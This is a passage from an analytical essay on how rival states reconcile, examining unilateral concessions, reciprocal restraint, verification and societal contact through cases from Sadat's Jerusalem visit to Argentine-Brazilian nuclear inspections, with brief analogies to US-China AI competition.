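Even an expansionist United States could easily have paused its atmospheric tests, so the pause gave Soviet leaders little reason to think better of American aims. It helped two governments frightened by the Cuban crisis reach a bargain they both already wanted. The result was a détente, though both sides kept testing underground.

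### Sadat's visit to Jerusalem, November 1977

Egypt and Israel fought four wars between 1948 and 1973. On 9 November 1977, President Anwar Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he was ready to go to Israel and address its parliament, the Knesset. Before he landed there ten days later, the Israeli chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned publicly that the offer might be a deception like the one before Egypt's surprise attack of 1973.

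Sadat conceded recognition of Israel. Arab governments had agreed in 1967 not to recognize Israel or negotiate with it, and by speaking in the Knesset he broke with both policies in a way he could not undo. He gave up no territory, and in his speech he demanded that Israel leave all the land it had occupied in 1967. His foreign minister resigned before the trip. The Arab League suspended Egypt in 1979, after the peace treaty, and Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981.

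Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, welcomed Sadat at once, and in December 1977 offered to return the Sinai peninsula to Egypt while keeping Israeli settlements there. Talks then stalled. In September 1978, thirteen days of negotiation with President Jimmy Carter at Camp David produced an outline agreement. The two countries signed a peace treaty in March 1979, sixteen months after Sadat's visit, and Israel completed its main withdrawal from Sinai in April 1982.

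Kupchan quotes Boulding, who cites the visit as the kind of dramatic act that can start a GRIT process. The visit was public and unexpected, but Osgood wanted a series of steps that began with small risks, and Sadat took most of the risk in a single step. The visit answered Israeli doubts about whether Egypt would accept Israel's existence. It could not settle who should have Sinai or what should happen to the Palestinians, and negotiations over those questions took up most of the following sixteen months.

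### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

The Soviet Union stopped all its nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the country for less than five months, invited the United States to join the pause and extended it several times although the United States did not join.

The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda. Its officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy round of testing, and argued that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the pause. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after waiting more than eighteen months for the United States to stop testing too.

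Gorbachev followed several of Osgood's rules. He announced the pause publicly, invited a response, and continued for a long time without one. The Soviet military gave up a year and a half of weapons development, which was a larger sacrifice than Kennedy's. But a pause in testing, like a pause in training AI models, can end overnight. American officials also thought a hostile Soviet Union would gladly stop for a while to win over Western public opinion. They had set *q* close to 1, and extending the same pause gave them little reason to lower it.

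### The troop cuts of December 1988

By the end of 1987 the two governments had signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Wheeler, Baker and Considine describe it in *Trust or verification* as abolishing an entire class of nuclear weapons. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

Gorbachev then went further without a treaty. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years and remove 10,000 tanks from its forces in Europe and the western Soviet Union. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. These divisions were among the forces it would have needed for a surprise attack on Western Europe, and it could not quickly rebuild and return them. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief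 of the general staff, left his post at the same time.

Washington still took months to respond. President George H. W. Bush, who took office in January 1989, ordered a long policy review, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that month that the Cold War was not over. In late May Bush proposed equal limits on American and Soviet troops in Europe. A treaty limiting conventional forces across the continent followed in November 1990, nearly two years after Gorbachev's speech. By then the Soviet Union had let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, which was much stronger evidence of its aims than any troop cut. It is therefore impossible to say how much the 1988 announcement achieved on its own.

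The size of a concession does not explain why a rival believes it. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced a cut of 1.2 million troops, more than twice the cut it announced in 1988. Bowen used archives to study how American officials judged nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, and concludes that they judged five correctly, including the 1988 cut but not the 1956 one.

Bowen argues that officials believe a concession when the foreign leader has risked their own political position to make it, by acting against a powerful group at home such as the army. That would explain why troop numbers are a poor guide to whether a concession will be believed, since a dictator can impose a cut at little personal risk. A leader who defies the generals will suffer if the policy fails, and so has little reason to do it as a trick.

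### Whether the stronger side moves first

Kupchan claims that the stronger rival usually makes the first concession. That was true of Kennedy in 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but not of Sadat, since Israel was the stronger military power and held Egyptian land.

Gorbachev's concessions are hard to classify as coming from the stronger or the weaker side. The Soviet Union and its allies had many more tanks in Europe than NATO, and he offered to cut where his side was ahead. But the Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one and could not support the arms race for long. By most broad measures of power, the Soviet Union was the weaker side, and it repeatedly made the first concession.

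Kupchan illustrates the advantage of strength with a scene from the film *The Hunt for Red October*, in which an American submarine commander reveals his position to a Soviet submarine that may be trying to defect. He can take the risk partly because he has the other vessel within range and is ready to fire. But his ability to respond if he has misjudged the other commander protects him, and a weaker state may have that ability too. A state that moves first therefore probably needs security more than superior strength. The Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear warheads in 1988, so it could withdraw tank divisions without inviting an invasion. Britain could concede territory in the Americas without endangering itself at home.

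The Soviet case does support Kupchan's point that a weaker state's gesture can look like desperation. Many American officials concluded that Soviet weakness and American pressure had forced Gorbachev's hand. A forced concession is better evidence of a state's means than of its aims, and it gives the stronger side a reason to keep pressing. Washington did reciprocate, but it also took advantage of the Soviet position. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the Reagan and Bush administrations shaped the reductions in strategic nuclear arms to support American military primacy.

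### Whether anyone can read intentions at all

The political scientist David Edelstein doubts that concessions reveal much about a rival's intentions. In a passage that Kupchan quotes, he calls both a state's domestic character and its behaviour "of only limited value as indicators of intentions". Leaders leave office, regimes fall, and a state that behaves well this year may change with little warning. Governments know this, so they remain wary even when they judge a rival to be friendly.

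Rosato also doubts that great powers can trust each other. His book chapter *The End of the Cold War* examines American and Soviet leaders between 1985 and 1990. Bush spent months reviewing policy after the troop cuts, which is consistent with Rosato's doubt.

Kydd and Charles Glaser reply that a state can choose actions that are easier to interpret. It can make an unambiguous concession that gives up something valuable and is hard to reverse, such as destroying fortifications or handing over territory. Even a rival that doubts the state's motives can see that the state has become less able to attack. This is why disbanding tank divisions was more persuasive than pausing nuclear tests.

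A unilateral concession is better evidence of a government's present intentions than of its future ones. American officials who decided by 1990 that Gorbachev did not want war were right, but he was out of power by the end of 1991. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine. It also developed a new missile that, according to the United States, violated the INF Treaty, which ended in 2019. Destroying the old missiles had delayed a hostile successor government but did not prevent it from building new ones.

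Edelstein's argument still leaves room for cooperation, because a government does not need to be certain of its rival's aims. In the worked example, it had to believe there was a two-thirds chance that its rival was not expansionist, but that threshold depends on how much it would lose if it were wrong. If it could limit the damage so that being exploited gave it a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one half. A concession would then be enough to persuade it even if one expansionist in four would make it, rather than one in eight. Early warning of cheating, or forces held in reserve, can therefore partly make up for uncertainty about a rival's aims. They would not help much against a rival that is almost certainly expansionist, and the Munich agreement of 1938 is the usual warning against conceding to one.

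## How reciprocal restraint is kept going and checked

In reciprocal restraint, the second phase of Kupchan's sequence, governments can judge a rival by its record, whereas American officials had only a single act to judge when Gorbachev announced his troop cuts in 1988. That record matters most if the rival held back even when it could have gained by acting.

### Binding oneself and binding each other

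A state can bind itself by acting alone, usually in a way it can reverse, or states can bind each other by accepting common rules, which may include a ceiling on weapons or a right to send inspectors. Britain bound itself when it withdrew its squadrons from the Americas after 1904. No treaty required the withdrawal, and no American inspectors verified it.

Kupchan draws on the political scientist John Ikenberry to explain why a strong state would accept such limits. A strong state that forgoes gains it could take now gives weaker states less reason to resist it later. Kupchan adds that after years of restraint, the weaker states may even find its power reassuring.

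Self-binding is faster because nobody has to negotiate. But each government must judge for itself whether the other has kept its word, and how to respond if it seems not to have.

### Why strict reciprocity breaks down

The obvious policy is tit-for-tat, copying the rival's last move. This rule won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It works well as long as each side reads the other's moves correctly.

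Suppose two governments play the prisoner's dilemma every month. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Both play tit-for-tat, which means they start by holding back and then copy the other's last move. Both hold back until B mistakes a routine exercise by A for a mobilization. The next month B retaliates, while A, which saw B hold back, holds back again. The month after that, A retaliates and B holds back. They keep taking turns until one of them makes another mistake, which may restore restraint or leave both retaliating every month.

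Each government copies the other's last move, with a small chance of error each time, so after enough months each is as likely to retaliate as to hold back. The average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25. Better observation delays this result but does not prevent it, even if the governments misread only one move in a thousand.

This assumes that rivals are as likely to mistake hostility for restraint as the reverse, but they mostly err toward suspicion. If they only mistake restraint for hostility, tit-for-tat ends in permanent retaliation, because neither side will hold back first.

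The remedy is for each government to keep answering restraint with restraint, but also to let some apparent violations pass, chosen at random so that its rival cannot count on it. The table shows how often each side then holds back in the long run, assuming errors are equally likely in both directions.

| Apparent violations forgiven | Restraint if they misread 1 move in 100 | Restraint if they misread 1 move in 20 |
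|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One in ten | 92% | 76% |
| One in three | 98% | 92% |

Forgiving cheating more than a third of the time would invite exploitation. A rival that cheats once and then returns to restraint gains 2, by getting 5 instead of 3. If the other side retaliates the next month, the cheater loses 3, by getting 0 instead of 3. If the other side forgives with probability *g*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), so cheating brings a net gain whenever *g* is greater than one third. Per Molander published this limit in 1985, and the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the strategy well known in 1992 as "generous tit-for-tat".

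The one-third figure depends on these payoffs and on several assumptions:

- The game has no known last round.
- Governments value next month's payoff as much as this month's.
- Mistakes are rare and independent of each other.
- Each side has only two choices and reacts only to the last round.

If a government values next month at nine tenths of this month, its rival must forgive it less often to keep cheating from paying off, and the limit falls to about a quarter. The model also assumes that a state can survive exploitation and play again. A state that might lose a war or a decisive arms race cannot safely forgive an apparent violation on that scale without finding out whether it was real. Inspection can help it find out, and can also reduce the number of mistakes.

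### Argentina and Brazil: the river and the first agreement

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil had plans for war with each other. Both had military governments, and by the end of the decade both were secretly working on uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or, taken further, material for bombs. Neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which they thought kept nuclear technology in the hands of the major powers. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) uses declassified documents and a three-day conference with former officials of both countries to reconstruct what followed.

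Brazil and Argentina's worst quarrel was over the Paraná River, where Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam a few kilometres upstream from Argentina. Argentina fought the project at the United Nations and elsewhere. In 1974 Brazil's president said nuclear talks could progress only after the river dispute was settled. When Brazil suggested nuclear cooperation in August 1979, Argentina also said the dispute had to be settled first.

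The three countries settled the dispute that October. Argentina accepted Brazil's plans for the dam, and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the treaty governing the use of the river. Officials had failed four times since 1967 to draft a nuclear agreement, but after the settlement they needed only seven months. In May 1980 President João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Argentina since 1935, and he and General Jorge Videla signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. It did not provide for mutual inspections, which the American congressman Paul Findley had proposed in 1977 and Brazil had immediately rejected.

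### Alarms that did not lead to retaliation

Over the next few years each country learned things about the other that could have restarted the rivalry. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium at its secret Pilcaniyeu plant. Argentina's president had told Brazil beforehand in a personal letter, and President Figueiredo wrote back with congratulations. Brazil's nuclear establishment stepped up its own enrichment work, but the government did not treat the plant as a military threat. A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy had studied Pilcaniyeu's electricity supply and concluded that it could not power enough compressors to enrich uranium on a significant scale. This crude form of verification did not need Argentina's permission.

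Argentina returned to civilian rule the next month under President Raúl Alfonsín. In May 1984 a Brazilian diplomat unofficially suggested that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but Brazil's foreign ministry could not win support from the rest of the government and had to withdraw the idea. Argentina then proposed mutual inspections, which Brazil considered too sensitive.

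In October 1985 Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice changed course to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Alfonsín still went to Brazil the following month to meet President José Sarney, whose own country had returned to civilian rule that March. Alfonsín offered on the spot to visit the Itaipu dam, which showed Brazilians that Argentina considered the old quarrel closed. The two presidents declared that their nuclear programmes were purely peaceful. Argentina wanted the declaration to mention "bilateral safeguards", but Brazil would agree only to a joint working group.

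A more serious alarm came in August 1986, when the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed that Brazil's air force had drilled deep shafts at Cachimbo, apparently for nuclear tests. The Brazilian government told Argentina that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who had been in charge of nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, recalled that relations were good at the time and "we did not ask for more".

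Argentina responded with the kind of forgiveness the model supports, but the shafts may not have been a false alarm. In September 1990, Brazil's science minister disclosed that President Fernando Collor had received a 50-page armed forces plan for developing nuclear weapons. Collor publicly sealed a shaft at Cachimbo that month. Argentina could not check what it was forgiving, and might have regretted its response under a different Brazilian president.

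### The visits and the inspectors

Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. That September he sent an ambassador, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could now enrich uranium too, before Brazil announced it publicly. Ricupero thought the news helped, because Brazilian officials who had resisted cooperation while their country was behind no longer had to fear that cooperation would keep it behind. "It was as if we had tied the game", he said. Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988, and Sarney saw Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza in November.

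A president touring a plant cannot tell how much uranium it has enriched, but Alfonsín's visit led to demands for more openness. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission had feared this and advised Sarney against inviting him. Technicians began to visit as well, and the working group became a permanent committee.

In November 1990 Collor and President Carlos Menem of Argentina agreed on a common system for accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it. An agreement in December 1991 added inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

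The system covers all nuclear material in Brazil and Argentina, including at once-secret enrichment plants. Operators declare what they hold, and inspectors check the records by counting, weighing and sampling the material. They use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, so each government learns about the other from its own citizens. The method can also protect industrial secrets. Brazil has hidden its centrifuges behind panels while inspectors measure the uranium going in and coming out.

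In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors, supervised 75 facilities and carried out 119 inspections. Inspections are split about evenly between the two countries. ABACC's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counts 55 in Argentina and 56 in Brazil. Their frequency depends on the plant. In the mid-1990s inspectors usually visited Argentina's fuel factory four times a year, including one visit for a full stock count. An operator who knows the schedule could move material between visits, but ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) also records unannounced and short-notice random inspections.

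### What civilian rule contributed

Cooperation began under military rule. Pereira's (2017) dissertation finds that military officials dominated the contacts from 1979 to 1982, and that civilians gained influence from 1983 and predominated from 1988. Mallea and colleagues say the transition to democracy stimulated cooperation but was not a precondition for it.

Civilian presidents took all of the more intrusive steps, from the visits to the inspections. But money was also short in both countries, and finance ministries thought that suspicions about the nuclear programmes discouraged foreign investment. We cannot say how far military governments would have gone under the same pressures.

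The case may also have been easier than it looks. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that the two countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Spektor's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (2015) found that supporters of nuclear weapons never dominated Brazil's armed forces. The navy, which won control of most of the nuclear programme, wanted reactors for submarines and argued against weapons.

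Both governments also resented American pressure, and inspecting each other let them answer foreigners who suspected them of building bombs. ABACC therefore confirmed restraint that both governments already largely wanted. It is much weaker evidence that inspectors could have stopped an arms race already under way.

### The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992

Argentina and Brazil took almost twelve years to get from the river accord to a joint inspectorate, but the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged much larger promises in eight days. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup against Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for use in battle. The United States would destroy all its ground-launched ones, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock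 of nuclear bombs by about two thirds. Gorbachev announced largely matching cuts on 5 October. After the Soviet Union dissolved, President Boris Yeltsin renewed the Soviet promises for Russia in January 1992 and went slightly further.

Both governments were afraid that Soviet weapons would fall into the wrong hands. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that an armed group in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. Parallel announcements avoided long negotiations and a vote in the US Senate, but they left out data exchange and inspections. Gorbachev had proposed a binding follow-up treaty that both sides could verify, but Washington was not ready to negotiate one.

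Sokov and Potter credit the initiatives with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a deeper reduction than any treaty has achieved. The Russian share is uncertain because Russia says it has cut its stock by 75 percent but has never said how many weapons it started with. One unofficial estimate puts the Soviet stock in 1991 at almost 22,000. A 75 percent cut would have left about 5,000 in the early 2000s, including retired weapons waiting for dismantlement.

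The two governments also turned out to mean different things by "central storage", where both had promised to move some weapons. Americans took it to mean sites far from the bases where the missiles, ships and aircraft were, while Russians took it to mean any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including those at naval bases. A treaty negotiation would probably have exposed the difference before anyone signed. In 2007 the general in charge of the nuclear department said that Russia no longer kept tactical nuclear weapons on its ships and submarines but could put them back if necessary.

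From 1997 Russia and NATO exchanged percentage figures for their cuts, but they stopped after the Kosovo war of 1999. The United States finished its cuts in 2003, five years late. In 2004 Russia said that its own were almost complete, but six months later it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, which it called a gesture of goodwill. Sokov and Potter think Russia probably finished its cuts anyway, two or three years later. In 2018 Russia said that the initiatives remained "fully relevant". According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, a later State Department review found that Russia was meeting its obligations under them.

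The initiatives succeeded mainly because both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons anyway. Each also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so neither would have been in much greater danger if the other had secretly kept some tactical ones. Later presidents found the method hard to repeat. When George W. Bush proposed in 2001 that the two countries cut their arsenals without a formal agreement, Vladimir Putin pressed for a treaty and got a very short one. Moscow turned down a similar proposal from Barack Obama in 2013.

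### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. It had destroyed its stocks by 1973. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable, and unnecessary for a country with nuclear ones, so the United States lost little by giving them up. The decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

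The convention has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

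Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was sincere, but Soviet officials could not confirm that. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. We do not know whether inspections in the United States would have changed Soviet policy. Without them, Soviet officials who wanted to continue their own programme could say that the Americans were doing the same.

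Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention would have been hard to check in any case. The equipment that grows anthrax for a weapon can also make vaccines, and a weapons laboratory needs no distinctive building that a satellite could recognize. In the 1990s Russia, Britain and the United States tried visiting one another's sites, but the effort broke down in disputes over access, above all to Russian military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

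### When restraint needs checking

Neither the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives nor the Biological Weapons Convention provided for inspections. By 1991, officers in Washington and Moscow mostly saw tactical nuclear weapons as a burden, while the Soviet military saw biological weapons as worth keeping in secret. A government deciding whether to rely on unverified promises therefore has to ask what its rival would do if it had made no promise.

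Each state also has to consider how much of its rival's restraint it could observe for itself. Satellites could show whether Soviet tank divisions had left Eastern Europe, so Gorbachev's troop cuts needed few inspectors. It is much harder to tell from outside what a biological laboratory is doing, or whether a data centre is training an AI model beyond an agreed limit.

Finally, the need for verification depends on how much damage a hidden violation could do. The Soviet biological programme did not decide the Cold War, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. The United States had therefore been safe enough to renounce biological weapons without verifying Soviet compliance, but treating the Soviet signature as evidence of good intentions would have been a mistake. Restraint without verification is too dangerous when a rival has a motive to cheat, can hide it, and could gain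 a decisive advantage.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

Verification can also clear a rival of a false charge. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it. During the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded at distant instruments. The rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs more of the waves' energy than the rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada tests made Soviet explosions look too large. Scientists knew about the problem but disagreed about how much to correct for it. The error encouraged suspicion of the Soviet Union, and errors of that kind do the most harm to strict reciprocity.

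The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions more directly by burying a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. But this would put foreign scientists and their instruments next to a nuclear weapon at the host country's test site. Soviet officials preferred to rely on seismic measurements.

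The two governments agreed to try both methods together on one explosion in each country. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The host country measured each explosion too, so the teams could compare results. The two sides also had to agree on safeguards to stop the cables from picking up information about the bombs' designs.

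In the experiment, each government let the other's scientists into its test site for a single test, in return for the same access. Neither had to trust the other or accept new limits on its weapons. Afterward, both sides could check their seismic estimates against known explosions, and both had experience of working at each other's sites. In June 1990 they signed new verification rules that used both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. Some of the weapons scientists who had met at the two test sites later worked together in the 1990s on securing nuclear material in Russia.

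## What contact between societies adds, and whether trade comes first

The American and Soviet weapons scientists could meet at the two test sites in 1988 only because their governments had first agreed on a joint experiment. Kupchan thinks contact between rival societies usually starts to help after their leaders have begun to ease the rivalry. An older and more hopeful view is that people who trade, travel and study together come to trust each other first, and then their governments do. If that is right, governments that agree on little else can still bring peace closer by promoting trade and exchange.

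### Two orders of cause

Karl Deutsch held the older view, though he never claimed that trade was enough. As Kupchan summarizes him, he also thought it helped if the countries saw a common threat, had compatible values and responsive governments, and included a strong state willing to lead.

Kupchan uses much of Deutsch's account of contact in his third phase, societal integration. But in his opening chapter, reprinted as CFR's *Excerpt*, he calls the role of commerce "ancillary". He expects contact to help in three ways once leaders have begun a reconciliation.

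First, it creates groups with a stake in peace. Besides exporters, Kupchan includes the armed forces, which can drop an expensive commitment, and political parties that favour openness. When these parties succeed in one country, that tends to help similar parties in the other.

Contact also helps officials get to know each other, and those who meet often may come to define problems in the same way. Kupchan cites experiments, reviewed by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in which people cooperated much more after talking face to face.

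Finally, contact helps the policy outlast the leaders who began it, because a new government that wants to abandon it has to overcome opposition from the ministries, firms and voters who have come to rely on it.

Statistical studies have not settled whether trade or peace comes first. In 1997 John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries that traded heavily with each other had fewer military disputes during the Cold War. Katherine Barbieri, studying 1870 to 1938, had found that close economic ties made disputes more likely. The main difficulty is that peace also encourages trade, since firms avoid countries that their own government may soon fight. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny estimated both effects together in 2004 and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. In 2010 Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied that this result came from failing to account properly for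 countries' size and the distance between them. After accounting for both, they found that trade and conflict affected each other.

Even if trade prevents some clashes, that would not prove Deutsch right, because two rivals can avoid fighting for decades and still plan for war.

### Britain and Germany before 1914

Britain and Germany traded more with each other even as their rivalry grew worse and both built battleships to use against each other. By 1913 Britain was Germany's largest export market, and Germany was Britain's second largest, after India. Lloyd's of London insured much of the German merchant fleet. Before the First World War, its representatives told British defence planners that Lloyd's would have to pay German owners for ships that the Royal Navy sank.

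Trade had given London's financiers a stake in peace. As the crisis peaked in the summer of 1914, leading financiers urged the government to stay out of the war. Ministers overrode them because they feared German domination of the continent more than a financial collapse.

Defenders of trade have two good replies. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu point out that the war began between countries with weaker economic ties, above all Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, and reached Britain through its commitments on the continent. Dale Copeland argues that expected trade matters more than current trade, and that German leaders feared losing access to markets and raw materials. These replies may explain why trade failed to prevent this particular war, but they don't explain why twenty years of heavy trade did so little to ease the naval rivalry, when Deutsch's order of cause predicts that it should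 have.

### Norway and Sweden

Sweden forced Norway into a union in 1814. Norway kept its own constitution and parliament, but the two countries shared a king, and Sweden controlled foreign policy. From the 1880s Norwegians demanded their own consuls abroad. According to *1905. The War that never took place* (2013), Sweden had a plan for a western campaign by 1893 and updated it in 1903. Norway bought warships and built border forts. According to newsinenglish.no, as many as 1,300 soldiers manned one pair of forts on the main road to Sweden.

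On 7 June 1905 the Norwegian parliament declared that the king no longer reigned in Norway. Negotiators met at Karlstad in Sweden that August. When the talks nearly collapsed in September, Sweden sent marines to the border and Norway mobilized troops. The two sides then agreed to keep a zone ten kilometres deep on each side of the southern border free of forts and military depots. Norway also had to demolish its new forts, a condition Sweden had set for accepting its independence. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, which describes the terms in *Territorial Disarmament in Northern Europe*, credits the zone with strengthening good relations over time.

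This looks like the order Kupchan describes, with a political settlement first and trust later. But the two societies were already closely connected. The historian Roald Berg notes in *The Nineteenth Century Norwegian-Swedish Border* (2009) that the first railway between the capitals opened in 1871 and cut the journey from five or six days to 17 hours. In 1904, while each army was still planning for war against the other, the two general staffs secretly agreed to defend a northern railway together if Russia attacked.

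Berg argues that the border had really been disarmed since the 1820s, and that nobody thought the new forts could stop an army. He attaches more importance to the Klarälven, a river that rises in Norway and supplied Swedish farms, loggers and power stations. Sweden insisted on a guarantee that Norway would not divert it, and Norway agreed. Sweden's economic dependence on the river made a political settlement more urgent and gave Norway something valuable to offer.

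Contact between the two labour movements also helped. The Swedish Social Democrats, led by Hjalmar Branting, threatened a general strike against a war and campaigned under the slogan "Hands off Norway, King". More than 30,000 people joined the 1905 May Day march in Stockholm, where campaigners carried a banner calling for peace with Norway. *1905. The War that never took place* credits this movement with the peaceful outcome. This claim is hard to prove, and Berg considers the danger of war a myth. But the governments could not have been certain that conscripts would fight.

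Contact before 1905 therefore gave Norway and Sweden more to lose from war and made war less popular, although it did not settle their dispute over the union. The 1905 settlement did not produce trust at once. The two countries exchanged military threats over a lobster fishing ground before an international tribunal awarded it to Sweden in 1909. After the First World War, a British envoy to Norway reported that the Scandinavian peoples "dislike and distrust each other still".

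Norway and Sweden developed closer ties gradually. In August 1914 their governments promised not to fight each other whatever happened in the wider war. By the 1950s their citizens could cross the border without passports and work on either side. Ericson (2000) concludes in *A Realist Stable Peace* that shared democracy contributed to the peace up to 1940, but that the balance of power mattered too. The two countries ended the neutral zone only in 1993 (*Avtal med Norge om upphävande av konventionen den 26 oktober 1905*, published by Sweden's foreign ministry). The Independent reported that they had agreed war between them was unlikely.

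### France and Germany, 1950 to 1963

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority. These industries supplied both countries' armies, and Schuman said pooling them would make war "materially impossible". Four other countries joined, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952. France gave up its hope of restricting German heavy industry, and West Germany accepted outside control over its coal and steel.

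This case partly supports both theories. The coal and steel pool began with a political decision, as Kupchan would expect, and much of the growth in trade came afterwards. But Jean Monnet, the French official who devised it, meant economic ties to lead to political unity. In the roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues, the political scientist Greg Anderson complains that Kupchan gets this history backwards and mentions Monnet only once. The pool suggests that the two views are more compatible than they seem. Trade alone had not reconciled France and Germany before 1914, but trade under common rules, which required a political bargain, gave their officials a reason to keep working together.

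The Élysée Treaty of January 1963 made contact between the governments routine. President Charles de Gaulle and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer agreed that the leaders would meet at least twice a year and their foreign and defence ministers every three months. That July the two governments set up a joint office for youth exchanges, which has since sent millions of young people across the border.

Adenauer left office in October 1963, and his successor, Ludwig Erhard, got on badly with de Gaulle and leaned toward Washington. France and West Germany disagreed about NATO, farm prices and British membership of the European Community, but the meetings and exchanges under the treaty continued.

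The strongest objection to using this case is that the United States made it possible. Seva Gunitsky, another contributor to the roundtable, says France held back toward Germany "under duress from the U.S." Anderson points to American aid under the Marshall Plan and to NATO. American troops in Germany protected France from both the Soviet Union and a German revival, so France risked much less by making its offer. Kupchan does not address the American role in his response, though he objects that Gunitsky dismisses the whole theory on the basis of three cases.

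The United States did not dictate the result, however. It pressed hard for a European army that would include German troops, but the French parliament rejected the plan in 1954. Greece and Turkey also received American aid and joined NATO, but they remained rivals. France probably would not have made its offer as early as 1950 without American protection, but that protection was not enough to reconcile two countries. The United States and China would have to reconcile without such a guarantee, since no stronger power can protect either from the other.

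### How the public story changes

In Kupchan's last phase, officials change their language first. Nicholson, a retired American diplomat who reviewed Kupchan's book, was particularly struck by how much leaders and the press could reshape public opinion.

In Scandinavia, the friendly and hostile stories coexisted for years. Branting called Norwegians "brothers and relatives" in 1895, when war seemed possible. In 1914, peace societies put up a monument on the border to celebrate a century without war. Yet *Sweden*, a historical and statistical handbook from about the same year, still blamed the end of the union on the "obstinate resistance" of the Norwegians and described deep animosity. The change eventually reached the schools. In the 1930s, associations founded in 1919 to promote Nordic cooperation had teachers and historians review one another's textbooks.

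French and German historians did something similar in 1951, when they agreed on recommendations for teaching their countries' past, including the causes of the First World War. In September 1962 de Gaulle toured West Germany and told young people, in German, that they were the children of a great people. By then the coal and steel pool had been running for ten years, so officials had begun working together well before the leaders announced a friendship.

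Growing trade gave some people in Britain a reason to speak well of Germany, but British portrayals of the country became more hostile over the same period. Erskine Childers's novel *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903) imagined a secret German plan to invade England. Fear of Germany also sold newspapers. In 1906 the Daily Mail serialized William Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910*, in which the German army's route passed through towns where the paper wanted more readers.

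### The United States and China in AI

Fewer students are moving between the United States and China, and joint AI research has levelled off, but Americans are using Chinese AI models more. Most leading Chinese-born researchers already in the United States have stayed there, while more of China's new leading researchers are staying in China.

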